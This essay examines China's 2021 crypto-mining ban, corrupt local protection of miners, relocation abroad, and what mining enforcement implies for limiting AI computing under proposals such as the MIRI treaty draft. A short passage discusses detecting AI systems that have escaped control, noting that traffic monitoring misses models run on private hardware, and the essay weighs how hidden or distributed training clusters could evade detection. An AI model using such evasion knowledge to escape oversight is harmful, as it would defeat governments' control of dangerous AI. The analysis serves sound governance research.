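The best-documented case of an official protecting miners is that of Xiao Yi, the former Communist Party chief of Fuzhou, a city in Jiangxi. In August 2023 a court in Hangzhou sentenced him to life in prison. Caixin's *Ex-Provincial Official Gets Life for Bribery and Aiding Crypto Mining* (2023) reported that he had taken more than 125 million yuan ($17.4 million) in bribes and illegally helped cryptocurrency miners.

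The official's life sentence was for bribery. According to ChainCatcher, the court gave him six years for abuse of power, which is apparently the charge that covered his support for mining. *Crypto-mining Chinese official given life in prison for scheme involving bribes* (Shen, 2023) also treats the two offences separately. The bribes went back to 2008, whereas he helped mining companies with public money, capital and electricity between 2017 and 2021. Headlines that linked the life sentence to mining therefore exaggerated the penalty for protecting miners.

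One company, Jiumu Group Genesis Technology, posed as a big-data and cloud-computing business. Xiao presented it as a model of the local digital economy. State television reported that he told the company to "put up a performance" when officials from elsewhere came to inspect. According to Coinlive, prosecutors said he had city departments fabricate statistical reports to hide the mining.

According to Shen, the hidden mining used a tenth of Fuzhou's electricity. Any power company would notice a load that large, but outside inspectors had to rely on the company and the city to tell them what the electricity was for, and Xiao had influence over both.

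Notice No. 1283 still relies on cities and counties to find cryptocurrency mines, although some have welcomed the investment. Outside inspectors therefore need information that local officials cannot alter, such as the national internet emergency centre's data on traffic to mining pools. Inspectors can also call a cloud business's customers to help check that it is genuine.

Most of Xiao's conduct came before the September notice, so the case does not show how common such protection was after the ban. But the government used it to warn others. Xiao was the first official the Party's discipline body expelled over alleged corruption linked to mining, according to Wang's *China accuses digital economy promoter of crypto-linked corruption*. TechNode's *Corrupt Chinese official case offers clues on the country's crypto mining ban* (2021) reported that three days after the expulsion, the government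 announced plans for another crackdown on large mines. State television broadcast Xiao's apology in January 2023.

An official who faces the same choice today risks prison, but only if someone above him finds out and decides to act. Reports from Xinjiang suggest that some officials still consider the risk acceptable. According to TheEnergyMag, the trouble there began when miners boasted about their sites on social media, where officials in Beijing could see them.

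## Relocation abroad and reuse of the equipment

When Chinese provinces shut down cryptocurrency mines in 2021, the owners still had their machines. George and colleagues used electricity and customs records to estimate how much power the ban saved in China and how much of that saving was offset by extra mining in the United States. They also studied what happened in 2022, when miners could no longer mine Ethereum but still had their graphics cards.

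### The fall in China's electricity use

The study uses a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose electricity use grew by 8% in ordinary provinces after the ban and by 3% in mining provinces. The method attributes the five-point difference to the ban, assuming electricity use would otherwise have grown at the same rate in both groups. George and colleagues compared Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia, Sichuan and Yunnan with China's other 27 provinces, month by month from January 2018 to July 2023. They allowed for each province's seasonal pattern and long-term trend, for the weather, and for anything that affected the whole country in a given month, such as the price of bitcoin.

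After May 2021, each mining province used on average 1,170 gigawatt-hours (GWh) less electricity a month than the comparison predicts, a reduction equal to 5% of its earlier consumption. The four provinces together used 4,679 GWh a month less. The study reports this as 0.59% of China's electricity use, although its pre-ban averages imply about 0.8%.

Several checks support the result. The two groups had moved in parallel before the ban, and the estimate hardly changed when the researchers controlled for Covid lockdowns or for each province's brightness at night, a rough measure of economic activity. But the margin of error is wide, with a 95% range from a fall of about 2,500 GWh per province to a rise of about 140 GWh. A variant that gives more weight to the most similar comparison provinces puts the fall at 1,039 GWh, with a range that only just excludes zero.

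The provinces also differ greatly:

| Province | Change in monthly use (GWh) | Equivalent constant power (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Inner Mongolia | −2,867 | −3.9 |
| Yunnan | −1,738 | −2.4 |
| Xinjiang | −444 | −0.6 |
| Sichuan | +354 | +0.5 |

The rise in Sichuan is too small to distinguish from zero. George and colleagues suggest small dams and slow enforcement as explanations. Another may be that many miners worked in Sichuan only during the rainy season and so never added much to its winter consumption.

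Bitcoin mining alone can't easily explain the other three figures. Xinjiang had more than half of China's hashrate before the 2020 rainy season, yet it accounts for only 9% of the fall. Yunnan had about 5% of the world's Bitcoin mining, according to Fortune (2021), or roughly 7.5 EH/s. To use 2.4 GW, its machines would have needed about 320 joules per terahash, three times as much as the old Antminers that police seized in Kosovo.

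Inner Mongolia accounts for 61% of the fall, and its government was closing other industries at the same time. Sixth Tone reported that Beijing had criticised the region for missing its energy targets, and that in March 2021 the region decided to push out several energy-intensive industries, including cryptocurrency mining. George and colleagues tried to account for such policies by controlling for the official energy warning of June 2021. However, Inner Mongolia was not among the nine provinces warned, so the control does not remove the effect of the region's other closures.

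With only four treated provinces, an unrelated change in one of them can shift the average substantially. Comparing a single province with 27 others can't separate the effect of the ban from that of anything else that began there around May 2021, even though the single-province estimates look very precise.

The study also found that fossil-fuel generation fell by 953 GWh a month per mining province, or 5.5%, but found no fall in wind, solar or hydropower generation. Even in Yunnan, which gets over 80% of its electricity from renewable sources, fossil generation fell by 903 GWh. A mine beside a dam uses power that could have gone to other customers, so coal plants have to supply them instead. After the ban, the mining provinces sent 14% more electricity to the rest of China, partly from two large dams that opened in June 2021. George and colleagues estimated that carbon dioxide emissions fell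 by 3.8 million tonnes a month, about 0.35% of China's emissions.

### Checking the total against the machines

Using 4,679 GWh in a month requires an average of about 6.4 GW. Multiplying China's hashrate by the energy its machines needed per calculation gives a separate estimate. China probably had around 69 EH/s before the ban.

The efficiency of the machines is less certain. Neumueller, who leads Cambridge's work on its electricity model, reported in 2022 that the model put the whole Bitcoin network at 137.76 EH/s and 96.48 terawatt-hours a year on 1 January 2021. At the resulting 80 joules per terahash, China's total would be 5.5 GW. The model's estimate for 2021 later proved too high. In *Bitcoin electricity consumption*, Neumueller (2023) explains that the model had assumed every profitable type of machine contributed equally to the hashrate, which gave old machines too much weight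 when high prices made almost all of them profitable. Cambridge cut its figure for 2021 from 104 to 89 terawatt-hours, according to Blockworks' *Why did Cambridge revise its bitcoin electricity consumption index?* The same proportional reduction would lower China's total to 4.7 GW.

The study's figure of 6.4 GW is the right order of magnitude but 16 to 36% more than Bitcoin mining probably used. Miners of Ethereum and other coins could account for some of the difference. The figure also includes mines that would have been built without the ban, because the study compares China with what would have happened otherwise. But Cambridge's data showed 39.6 EH/s in China again by January 2022, and any of those machines that ran in the four provinces should have made the measured fall smaller. The figure probably also includes some factories that closed for other reasons.

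### Machines and electricity in the United States

Customs records show that China exported more mining equipment after the ban. George and colleagues compared exports of mining machines and hashboards, the circuit boards that hold the mining chips, with those of similar goods such as scanners and keyboards. They then compared six established mining countries with the rest of the world. Exports of mining equipment to those six countries rose by 30% relative to the other goods.

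They conclude that the equipment went mainly to the United States, but their estimates are also consistent with most of it going elsewhere. In each of the two product categories, exports to the United States rose by $33.8 million a month, while exports to Kazakhstan, Russia, Canada, Malaysia and Iran rose by an average of $11.1 million each. Together, those five countries would have received $55.5 million, or 62% of the combined increase. The estimate for the five countries is much less precise than the one for the United States, so it does not establish that most of the equipment went to them. It does make it risky to treat the United States as the only important destination.

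American records also show an increase, with imports of mining machines from all countries growing by 58% relative to similar products and imports directly from China nearly doubling. The increase peaked several months after the ban. George and colleagues take this as a sign that it came partly from higher demand among American miners, and not only from Chinese owners selling their machines. American miners had reason to buy more, since each remaining miner earned more once the Chinese machines stopped. A ban in one country can therefore increase mining elsewhere even if no machines leave that country.

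A shortage of sites limited how quickly miners could restart the equipment. Neumueller cites evidence that owners kept even the newest machines in warehouses because no data centre had room for them. In *Geographic shift*, Rauchs (2021) reports that world hashrate fell by 38% in June 2021 and recovered by 20% in July and August, and infers that miners had redeployed some Chinese equipment overseas. Some of that recovery may have come from miners in China who had restarted behind foreign IP addresses.

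George and colleagues measured the effect on American electricity use by comparing five mining states with the other 43 on the US mainland. Use rose by an average of 416 GWh a month, or 2.4%, in each mining state. The total rise was 2,078 GWh a month, equivalent to a continuous load of about 2.8 GW. Businesses accounted for the rise, while household use did not change measurably. Industrial mining would produce this pattern, but so would new data centres and factories.

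The researchers chose the five states from pool data, and the increases do not follow the mining shares that the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance published for them:

| State | Share of US hashrate, December 2021 | Rise in monthly electricity use (GWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | 30.8% | 172 |
| Texas | 11.2% | 795 |
| Kentucky | 10.9% | 121 |
| New York | 9.8% | 234 |
| California | 7.9% | 759 |

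Later growth could explain the figure for Texas, since the shares are a snapshot and the electricity data continue to July 2023. California's figure is harder to explain. George and colleagues found no press reports of large mines there and suspect that some of its hashrate belongs to proxy servers. Without California, the increase averages 313 GWh a month per state, or about 1.7 GW in total across the remaining four states.

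American mining was also growing before the ban, from 15.74 EH/s in January 2021 to 26.18 EH/s in June. The study controls for each state's steady trend, but not for any acceleration that year's high bitcoin price would have caused anyway.

Older coal plants supplied much of the extra electricity. The study estimates that an older coal plant in a mining state generated about 42 GWh a month more than a similar plant elsewhere, and ran longer each day. Older coal plants in other states were cutting their output, so much of that gap may exist because output in mining states did not fall as fast. Newer coal plants and gas plants showed no clear increase.

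### How much of the saving disappeared abroad

George and colleagues calculate that extra mining in the United States offset 31% of the fall in Chinese electricity use and 37% of the fall in fossil generation. Both figures come from a single model of Chinese provinces and American states, in which electricity use rose by 419 GWh a month in each American mining state and, by their interpretation, fell by 1,692 GWh in each Chinese mining province.

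They seem to have misread the second number. As they define the model, 1,692 GWh is the gap between what happened in Chinese mining provinces and what happened in American mining states. Because use in the American states rose by 419 GWh, the fall in each Chinese province was 1,692 − 419 = 1,273 GWh, which is close to the 1,170 from their separate analysis of China. The share cancelled is then

(5 × 419) ÷ (4 × 1,273) = 41%

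and the same correction raises the figure for fossil generation from 37% to 54%. The separate Chinese and American estimates give 44% for electricity, or 27% if California doesn't count as a mining state. Since the Chinese fall is so uncertain, the true share could be well outside that range.

All these figures leave out mining that moved to other countries. The researchers had no monthly data on electricity consumption for Kazakhstan, Russia or Iran.

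### Kazakhstan's boom and power cuts

Kazakhstan borders Xinjiang and had cheap coal power. Its share of world hashrate rose from 8.2% in April 2021 to 18.1% in August, according to Rauchs. Part of that rise came from a fall in the world total. Kazakh hashrate itself grew by roughly 80%, from about 12 to 22 EH/s, and peaked at 27.31 EH/s in October. At 60 joules per terahash, the growth from April to October would have required about 0.9 GW, or 14% of the estimated Chinese saving.

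The country's grid could not supply that much extra power for long. Its operator, KEGOC, blamed shortages on breakdowns at power stations and on "digital mining consumers" who used over 1,000 MW. Forkast reports that failures at three plants had removed about the same amount of supply.

Officials disagreed about how much of the mining was unregistered. Fortune (2021) reported a government estimate that illegal mines might use twice as much electricity as registered ones. The energy minister, Magzum Mirzagaliyev, gave figures of over 600 MW for registered miners and 340 MW for the rest, according to The Block's *Following energy shortage, Kazakhstan is reining in 2021's stampede of crypto miners*. To produce October's peak hashrate on those 940 MW, the average machine would have needed only about 34 joules per terahash, which is unlikely for a fleet that included older equipment from China.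 If illegal mines used twice as much as registered ones, the total would be about 1,800 MW and the average about 66 joules per terahash, which is more plausible.

The restrictions first affected miners the government could identify. In September 2021, the hosting company Xive received an official inquiry about its operations. Xive's head, Didar Bekbauov, told BNN Bloomberg (2021) that after the site's owners completed the paperwork, the power began to fail about half the time, then 80% of the time, and finally stopped. He closed the larger of his two mines. By then, the government had changed the law to let KEGOC limit supply to miners during a shortage.

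Mirzagaliyev had promised that nobody planned to cut off registered miners, but a local miner told Forkast that in late January 2022 the authorities stopped all power for mining until the end of the month. A new charge on miners' electricity mattered much less. Blockworks' *Kazakhstan Government Regulations Threaten Bitcoin Mining Hotspot* puts it at 0.23 US cents per kilowatt-hour from January 2022, which would have cost the example machine about 18 cents a day, while a day without power cost it all its revenue.

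By January 2022 Kazakhstan's share of global Bitcoin hashrate had fallen to 13.2%, mostly because hashrate had grown faster elsewhere. Its own hashrate was 24.79 EH/s, only 9% below the October peak. Some miners were nevertheless preparing to relocate for the second time in a year, while Canaan, the Chinese machine maker, was adding 10,000 machines to its Kazakh operations.

### What Ethereum's miners did with their graphics cards

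On 15 September 2022 Ethereum replaced proof of work with a system that chooses who adds the next block according to how many coins they have pledged as security. After that, nobody could mine Ethereum in any country because the network no longer paid for calculations, and its hashrate dropped from about 830 TH/s to zero.

George and colleagues compared daily hashrates just before and after the change. Ethereum Classic, Ravencoin and Ergo, which people mine with GPUs, had some of the largest increases in their history. Bitcoin's hashrate hardly changed, as expected, since its miners use ASICs. This contrast is good evidence that GPU owners switched coins.

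The amount is less certain. George and colleagues add up increases of 245 TH/s and conclude that the move offset about 30% of the reduction. That total includes 60 TH/s for Litecoin and Dogecoin, which are mined mostly with ASICs made for those coins. Without those coins the share is 22%. Ethereum Classic gained 140 TH/s, or 17% of the reduction. Its hashrate is the only one properly comparable with Ethereum's, because the two coins used nearly the same calculation. George and colleagues call the 30% a rough approximation, and they consider it a lower bound because it doesn't include owners who later sold their cards for other uses.

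The smaller coins could not support all the displaced cards, because each new arrival reduced what the others earned.

The study's estimate of the electricity saved is much weaker. It compares hourly American consumption before and after the change and finds a drop of 16.6 GW. The entire Bitcoin network was using about 10.9 GW that month, according to Neumueller's figures. If a typical graphics card made 50 million attempts a second on 150 watts, all of Ethereum's miners worldwide used only about 2.5 GW. Even the study's lowest estimate, 6.8 GW for the United States alone, is nearly three times that.

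American air conditioning use also declines in mid-September. The researchers controlled for temperature, but their estimate rises from 16.6 to 28 GW when they leave out the three days on each side of the change, so it probably still includes some seasonal decline. The hashrate data show where the graphics cards went more reliably than the electricity data show how much power they had used.

### Mining sites turned into AI data centres

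In 2025 and 2026 several large American mining companies voluntarily began to give up Bitcoin mining and use their sites for AI. Protos' *Can the pivot to AI save crypto miners?* quotes their financial filings. Core Scientific expects to stop hosting other people's mining machines by 31 December 2026 and is also winding down its own mining. Bitfarms, now called Keel Infrastructure, plans to do the same during 2026 and 2027. TeraWulf still runs some mines but is putting new money into data centres instead of mining.

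These companies are reusing the land, the power contracts and the grid connection, but not the mining machines. Much of the building has to change too. According to CoinShares figures cited by Frances in *Bitcoin News Today*, AI infrastructure costs $8 to $15 million per megawatt, at least eight times as much as mining infrastructure, which costs $0.7 to $1 million.

Long contracts justify the expense, and listed miners had announced more than $70 billion of them by early 2026. One, between Core Scientific and the cloud company CoreWeave, is worth $10.2 billion over 12 years. Delivery was slower. Core Scientific had about 350 MW of AI capacity switched on and was charging customers for roughly 200 MW.

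Conversion does not remove mining altogether. Miners can tolerate interruptions that most AI customers would not accept, so CoinShares expects mining to move towards cheaper and less reliable power. The mining company Marathon has already set up containerised sites of about 10 MW to use this kind of power.

AI is only one reason why American mining has declined. *Bitcoin Miners Built an Empire. AI Wants the Power*, a newsletter article by inbitcoinwetrust, cites Luxor's October 2026 estimate that US hashrate fell from 389 to 335 EH/s in a year, but warns that thin profits, outages and equipment changes could also have contributed. The result also depends on the starting point, since Luxor's previous quarterly update showed a 7% year-on-year rise.

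Bitcoin's price had halved in the meantime. ChinaTechNews' *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026) reports that world hashrate fell by roughly 12% between late 2025 and July 2026, to about 868 EH/s, and attributes the fall to low prices, rising energy costs and the move to AI. That loss of more than 100 EH/s is larger than China's entire hashrate before the ban.

Luxor estimates that the United States lost 54 EH/s, which equals the output of about 490,000 of the example machines. Owners may have scrapped their machines, stored them or sold them to miners with cheaper power, and country totals do not show which.

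## What carries over to limits on AI computing

Most proposals to limit AI through its hardware target large data centres. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued that governments can control computing power more easily than data or algorithms because they can detect large clusters of chips, measure their capacity and deny people access to them, and because only a few companies make the chips. They also advised governments to leave small-scale computing alone. If governments can continue to do so, the most relevant part of the mining precedent is the month in which China disconnected its large mines.

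Policing AI computing would not remain possible if training needed far less computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need only 16 in about six years. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted the treaty to halt progress towards AI far more capable than people, which they think could cause human extinction.

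Small computers would also matter if the weights of a dangerous model became public. Weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable hardware can run the model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) gives the example of Qwen3.5, a family of models from February 2026 that included smaller versions and official instructions for running them on people's own machines. Rules based on the amount of training give a government few ways to control such models once people have downloaded them, although other laws may still apply to their use.

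Scher and colleagues warn that if training keeps needing less computing power, ordinary consumer computers will eventually be able to produce dangerous AI. They doubt anyone could monitor all those computers and think it would be wrong to try. Their proposed treaty would therefore restrict some AI research as well as hardware.

An old Bitcoin mining machine earns less as other miners add faster ones, but an old AI chip becomes more useful as algorithms improve. Its owner can train a more capable model with it than when it was new.

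The MIRI draft takes its precedents mainly from arms control, where governments owned most of the weapons. The mining bans are a closer parallel in one respect, because private owners had bought the machines on an open market and could keep them almost anywhere.

### Training a model and running one

Training is a long calculation that sets a model's weights. For an advanced model, it takes many chips that constantly exchange results, and it ends when the model is ready. Running the finished model (inference) takes far fewer chips per copy and continues as long as people use it. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), current compute governance is governance of training. The paper assesses ways to govern inference but concentrates on commercial providers, and it lists models people run on their own hardware as a limit on its coverage.

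The MIRI draft also concentrates on training, which it measures in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. Training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, and those between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, had already taken 3 × 10^24 FLOP. People could keep running existing models, since many of the weights are public and nobody could prevent it. The draft would only limit further training of these models, to 10^23 FLOP.

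Scher and colleagues accept that these limits would not be enough if just running a model could cause a catastrophe. Governments would then have to control inference too, with more invasive measures. In August 2025 they saw no clear sign that running existing models could substantially advance work on superintelligence, but developers have since released much more capable models. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) proposes an international agency that would oversee both training and running AI, and could lower its limits as algorithms improved.

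Mining is more like running a model than training one. A thousand mining machines produce the same hashrate in one hall as in a thousand flats, and each can earn money without the others. Copies of a model can also work separately. But a thousand chips in a thousand flats are much less useful for training, because ordinary internet connections are slow compared with the cables inside a data centre. Regulators who limit training can therefore ignore many small sites that they would have to police to limit the running of a dangerous public model.

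Researchers are reducing this difference with methods that need less communication between chips. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish training spread across several clusters from training on machines contributed by members of a community. They expect both to make training harder to detect and shut down, though they think export controls will remain relevant. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites start-ups that had trained models with up to 10 billion weights using machines on different continents. It is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the most advanced models. If they can, the paper warns that governments could, within a decade, lose the ability to physically detect advanced training runs.

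### The size of a site

The MIRI draft would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or chips with the same total capacity, outside a monitored facility. The H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, draws 700 watts. A server also needs power for its processors, memory and fans. Nvidia's data sheet for the DGX H100, a server with eight of the chips, gives a maximum of 10.2 kW.

Two such servers draw about 20 kW, the same as six of the mining machines in the earlier examples. The table's power figures for larger clusters are based on the same power per chip. The training times are from Scher and colleagues, who assume that the chips run at half their maximum speed in a low-precision number format.

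| H100s | Power | Mining machines with the same power | Days to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time allowed for finding clusters of this size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 20 kW | 6 | 731 | 2 years |
| 100 | 128 kW | 39 | 117 | 100 days |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 386 | 12 | 10 days |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 3,864 | 1.2 | 1 day |

The last column comes from an appendix to the draft. The treaty text gives governments only 120 days to find every cluster above the limit and move it into declared facilities. The two-year schedule is probably closer to what the drafters think is feasible, because they expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite hard to find.

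Inspectors have much less time to catch a prohibited training run than to catch a miner. If they find a miner late, he has earned some money, but they can still stop him from earning more. If they arrive after a training run has finished, the owner may have copied the weights. In the earlier example of a search through electricity records, inspectors took an average of 147 days to reach a suspected customer. By then, a site with 100 chips would have completed a prohibited training run.

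The 16-chip limit is meant to give inspectors more time, because a cluster of that size would need two years to train a model. But if the computing needed for training kept falling by two-thirds each year, 16 chips could train an equally capable model in 244 days a year from now and in 81 days a year later. To preserve the two-year margin, governments would have to lower the limit to about five chips after one year and to a single chip after two.

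*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), written for the Existential Risk Observatory, a research organisation, compares eight proposals, of which only four, including the MIRI draft, set numerical limits. Two other proposals would allow much larger clusters. *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 proposal by Miotti and colleagues, would require a licence at 10^17 operations a second and prohibit anything above 10^19. Aguirre would set each limit ten times higher. At the H100's 989 trillion operations a second, *A Narrow Path* would require a licence at about 100 chips and prohibit clusters of more than about 10,000. Aguirre's limits would be about 1,000 and 100,000 chips.

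The prohibitions with higher thresholds would apply to sites as large as the mines that China disconnected in 2021, while the MIRI limit would apply even to sites smaller than the average one that police raided in Malaysia, which had about 25 mining machines.

The supply of chips would restrict hidden AI computing more than the total power available. One official estimated that Iran's miners used 1,400 MW in late 2025, nearly all of it illegally. That much power would run about 1.1 million H100s in servers, or roughly 840,000 if cooling and other overheads added 30%. Scher and colleagues give a 2025 price of $500,000 for 16 H100s, so a million would cost about $31 billion. The 427,000 mining machines in the Iranian estimate would cost about $214 million at $500 each.

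Koopmanschap and Barten, using data from the research group Epoch AI, estimate that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips and attribute 1.12 million of them to China. Someone would need nearly as many chips as China's total to use as much power as the Iranian miners did, and few buyers could obtain that many at any price.

### How well outsiders can find the sites

Satellites can usually find a data centre that draws more than 10 MW, which is enough to run about 10,000 H100s at Koopmanschap and Barten's round figure of 1 kW each. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a fairly small building. At 1,000 chips the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and at 100 chips it is much like ordinary air conditioning.

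Koopmanschap and Barten's evidence for the 10 MW boundary is an image classifier that identified every data centre above it in a test sample and missed all four below it, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Four sites are too few to establish where detection fails. They acknowledge that they rely on a single public study and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also think a determined government might conceal 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

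Electricity data is no better for finding small sites. A constant load of 100 kW could belong to any of millions of American businesses with large refrigerators or round-the-clock operations. Far fewer customers use 10 MW, but some of them are miners. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American government survey that identified 137 mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. A search of American electricity records for hidden AI would therefore turn up many legal mines. Some mining companies are also now converting their sites to AI.

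Scher and colleagues likewise expect electricity monitoring to help only with clusters of 10,000 chips or more. For clusters of 16 to 100, they would rely mainly on compulsory reporting, payments to owners who hand over their chips, sting operations and surveillance of the black market. They do not expect authorities to ever register people who own a single chip.

### Who would steal the electricity

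Thai and Malaysian investigators found many mines because miners were stealing electricity. A hidden AI operator has much less reason to steal it. Sixteen H100s in servers use about 179,000 kWh a year, which costs $17,900 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. An owner who stole all of it would need 28 years to save the $500,000 that the chips cost. The example mining machine uses $2,890 worth of electricity a year at the same tariff, so an owner who stole it would save the machine's assumed price of $500 in nine weeks.

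The AI operator can also afford the full tariff. If he rents out each chip for $2 an hour, an invented but plausible price, he earns about $1.57 per kilowatt-hour, roughly 30 times what the mining machine earned in August 2026. Sichuan's surcharge of 2 yuan per kilowatt-hour would take a fifth of his revenue, whereas it would cost the miner about six times what he earns.

Two of the methods used against miners would do little against hidden AI computing. High electricity prices would not make it unprofitable, and comparing the electricity supplied through a feeder line with the amount billed would show no loss if the operator paid the bill. An electricity company would have to search the meter readings of paying customers, where even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if offenders are rare.

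Confiscation should deter a commercial operator more than a miner. Charging $2 an hour, with electricity at ten cents, the operator needs nearly two years to earn back the price of his chips, compared with 144 days for the old mining machine on unpaid power. Inspectors could therefore visit less often and he would still expect a loss. This calculation does not apply to someone who wants a trained model for his own use, because he does not need the chips to pay for themselves.

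### Partners who can see the work

Nearly every miner needs to connect to a pool, and an internet provider can often recognise that traffic. Someone who runs a public AI model on their own chips doesn't need a similar connection. Training at a single site also leaves few signs in internet traffic, because most of the communication is between chips inside the building, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out.

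A list of known addresses is more useful against software that depends on a company's model. One practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how public information could help detect AI systems that have escaped control, called monitoring traffic to AI providers' addresses "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". This method works like looking for connections to mining pools, and it misses models that run entirely on the owner's hardware. The study also quotes a security engineer who said "we never really succeeded" at automatically detecting abnormal server or browser behaviour, despite years of attempts.

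Training AI across many small sites requires partners. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider a network of thousands of consumer devices, which would defeat checks that focus on AI chips. They argue that whistleblower programmes and other checks on people could still work, because the network would need so many accomplices.

Such a network would be more exposed to informers than a group of small mines. In the earlier illustration, each person who knew about a mine had a 5% chance of reporting it in a given year. At that rate, if 100 people knowingly took part in an illegal training run, the chance of at least one report within a year would be over 99%. A single participant could also reveal the whole project, whereas when someone reports one of ten separate mines, the other nine can continue.

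Informers are useful only if they know the work is illegal and the authorities can act on their reports. Some participants may live in countries where the work is legal. *Hardware-Level Governance* also describes a "no off-switch problem" with distributed training, since a regulator has no central point to shut down. Officials might be unable to stop a training run even if they learned of it in its first week.

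### What the chips are for and who makes them

An inspector who finds a room of Bitcoin machines in China has found an offence, because the machines have no other use. A room of GPUs, however, could be used for film animation, scientific work or lawful AI work. The MIRI draft deals with this by basing its rule on the size of the cluster. Having more than 16 H100s in an undeclared building would break the rule, so an inspector would not have to establish what they were doing. China's notice of September 2021 also defined mining partly by the equipment.

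This test is less clear for other hardware. Scher and colleagues count any chips that people could use for AI, including some designed for other purposes, and acknowledge that there is no sharp line between AI chips and other chips. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards out of their analysis. Ethereum miners used such cards and switched many of them to mining other coins in 2022. If a ban covers only one use of a versatile chip, the owner can still earn money from its other uses, but also still has the means to resume the banned one.

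Inspectors would still have to know what the chips inside declared facilities were doing. The MIRI draft lists resident inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared calculations to check that the results match. Training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables could restrict a site to running finished models. Better methods of training over slow connections would weaken that safeguard.

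Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest comparing a data centre's actual power use with what its declared chips should need. This resembles the feeder balance and could reveal undeclared chips even when the operator pays for every kilowatt-hour, but it works only at sites that inspectors already know about. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that AI chips may share a building with other computers, a difficulty that miners also created for electricity companies. The MIRI draft therefore calls for governments to keep the two apart.

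The main advantage regulators of AI would have is control of supply. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines used to produce them, and two or three firms dominate the fast memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track each new chip from the factory to a monitored site and, in the worst case, halt production.

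Existing chips are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's data to the companies that own them. They expect investigators to trace all but about a million of the rest. A million chips would be enough for 62,500 clusters of 16. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China despite American export controls.

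The mining bans offer little evidence about how well supply controls would work. China did not restrict domestic sales of mining machines until February 2026, and Iran had no control over the foreign factories that made the machines smuggled into the country. An agreement that included the main chip-producing countries could start controlling the supply of chips at the factory.

Such controls may also weaken the concentration of chip production they depend on. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that further controls, such as monitoring devices built into chips, would give America's adversaries more reason to develop their own hardware. China already has a small domestic supply chain that makes some notable AI chips. Scher and colleagues hope to reduce this incentive by letting countries that join the treaty keep buying chips and excluding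 those that refuse.

### How much evasion a limit can tolerate

A mining ban can partly fail and still achieve something. If China's aim was to save electricity, each mine that stayed closed helped, even if others kept running in secret.

Scher and colleagues write that the creation of superintelligence by anyone, anywhere, "cannot be allowed to happen even once". If they are right, a rule that stops nine out of ten attempts has failed. But an attempt means a large training run, and one hidden cluster of 16 chips would take two years to reach even the draft's limit. Authorities could overlook thousands of such clusters without missing a prohibited run, as long as nobody combined them and training did not come to require much less computing power.

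If one copy of a public model in the wrong hands were enough to do great harm, a limit on running the model would have to prevent much more evasion than a mining ban does. Someone running that copy would not need to combine his chips with anyone else's, and the site could be as small as the Chinese college where one employee mined on 32 graphics cards. If the danger came only from large numbers of copies working at once, a partial ban would reduce it, much as a partial mining ban reduces electricity use.

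### Encouraging and misleading lessons

China closed its large mines quickly, which could encourage regulators. Large AI sites should be easier to close. Miners often keep their machines in containers they can move quickly, whereas AI companies, as George and colleagues point out, invest more in fixed equipment such as advanced cooling and fibre-optic connections. Each H100 also costs about 60 times as much as the example mining machine, so its owner has more to lose by hiding it.

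Honest owners would also have a better alternative. Under the MIRI draft, they could keep their chips, move them to a monitored facility and use them over the internet, as cloud customers already do. Governments could subsidise their electricity or buy the chips outright. Iran, by contrast, charged licensed miners far more for electricity than hidden ones paid.

Most of the hashrate that remained in China after the ban was probably in large halls that local officials tolerated. An international limit on AI would face the same problem with national governments, which might hide projects of their own. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to suspect each other of this, and they provide for satellite surveillance, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyse how the two countries would check each other's enforcement.

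A national ban on AI computing could also push work abroad faster than a mining ban does. Miners leaving China had to ship their machines, which left traces in customs records. George and colleagues note that companies can shift AI work between data centres in different countries over the internet. The chips stay where they are, so customs officers would have nothing to record. A treaty could cover this if the countries hosting the chips joined it and monitored work done for foreign customers.

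A sceptic could argue that the mining cases are misleading precedents because nearly all the offenders wanted money. A miner stops when he expects fines, confiscation and electricity to cost more than he earns. A government that wants a military advantage, or a group determined to build a powerful model, may accept losses that a miner would not. Calculations of how often to inspect miners or how much to fine them would therefore be of little use in deterring such offenders.

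That objection applies to only some owners. Companies that investigators can identify own more than three quarters of the chips in Epoch AI's data, and most of them need customers, staff and a good reputation. Ordinary penalties should work on them, which would leave intelligence agencies fewer chips to look for. The evidence about detection also holds whatever the owner's motive, because an electricity company sees the same steady 20 kW load whether the owner wants to make money or build a weapon.
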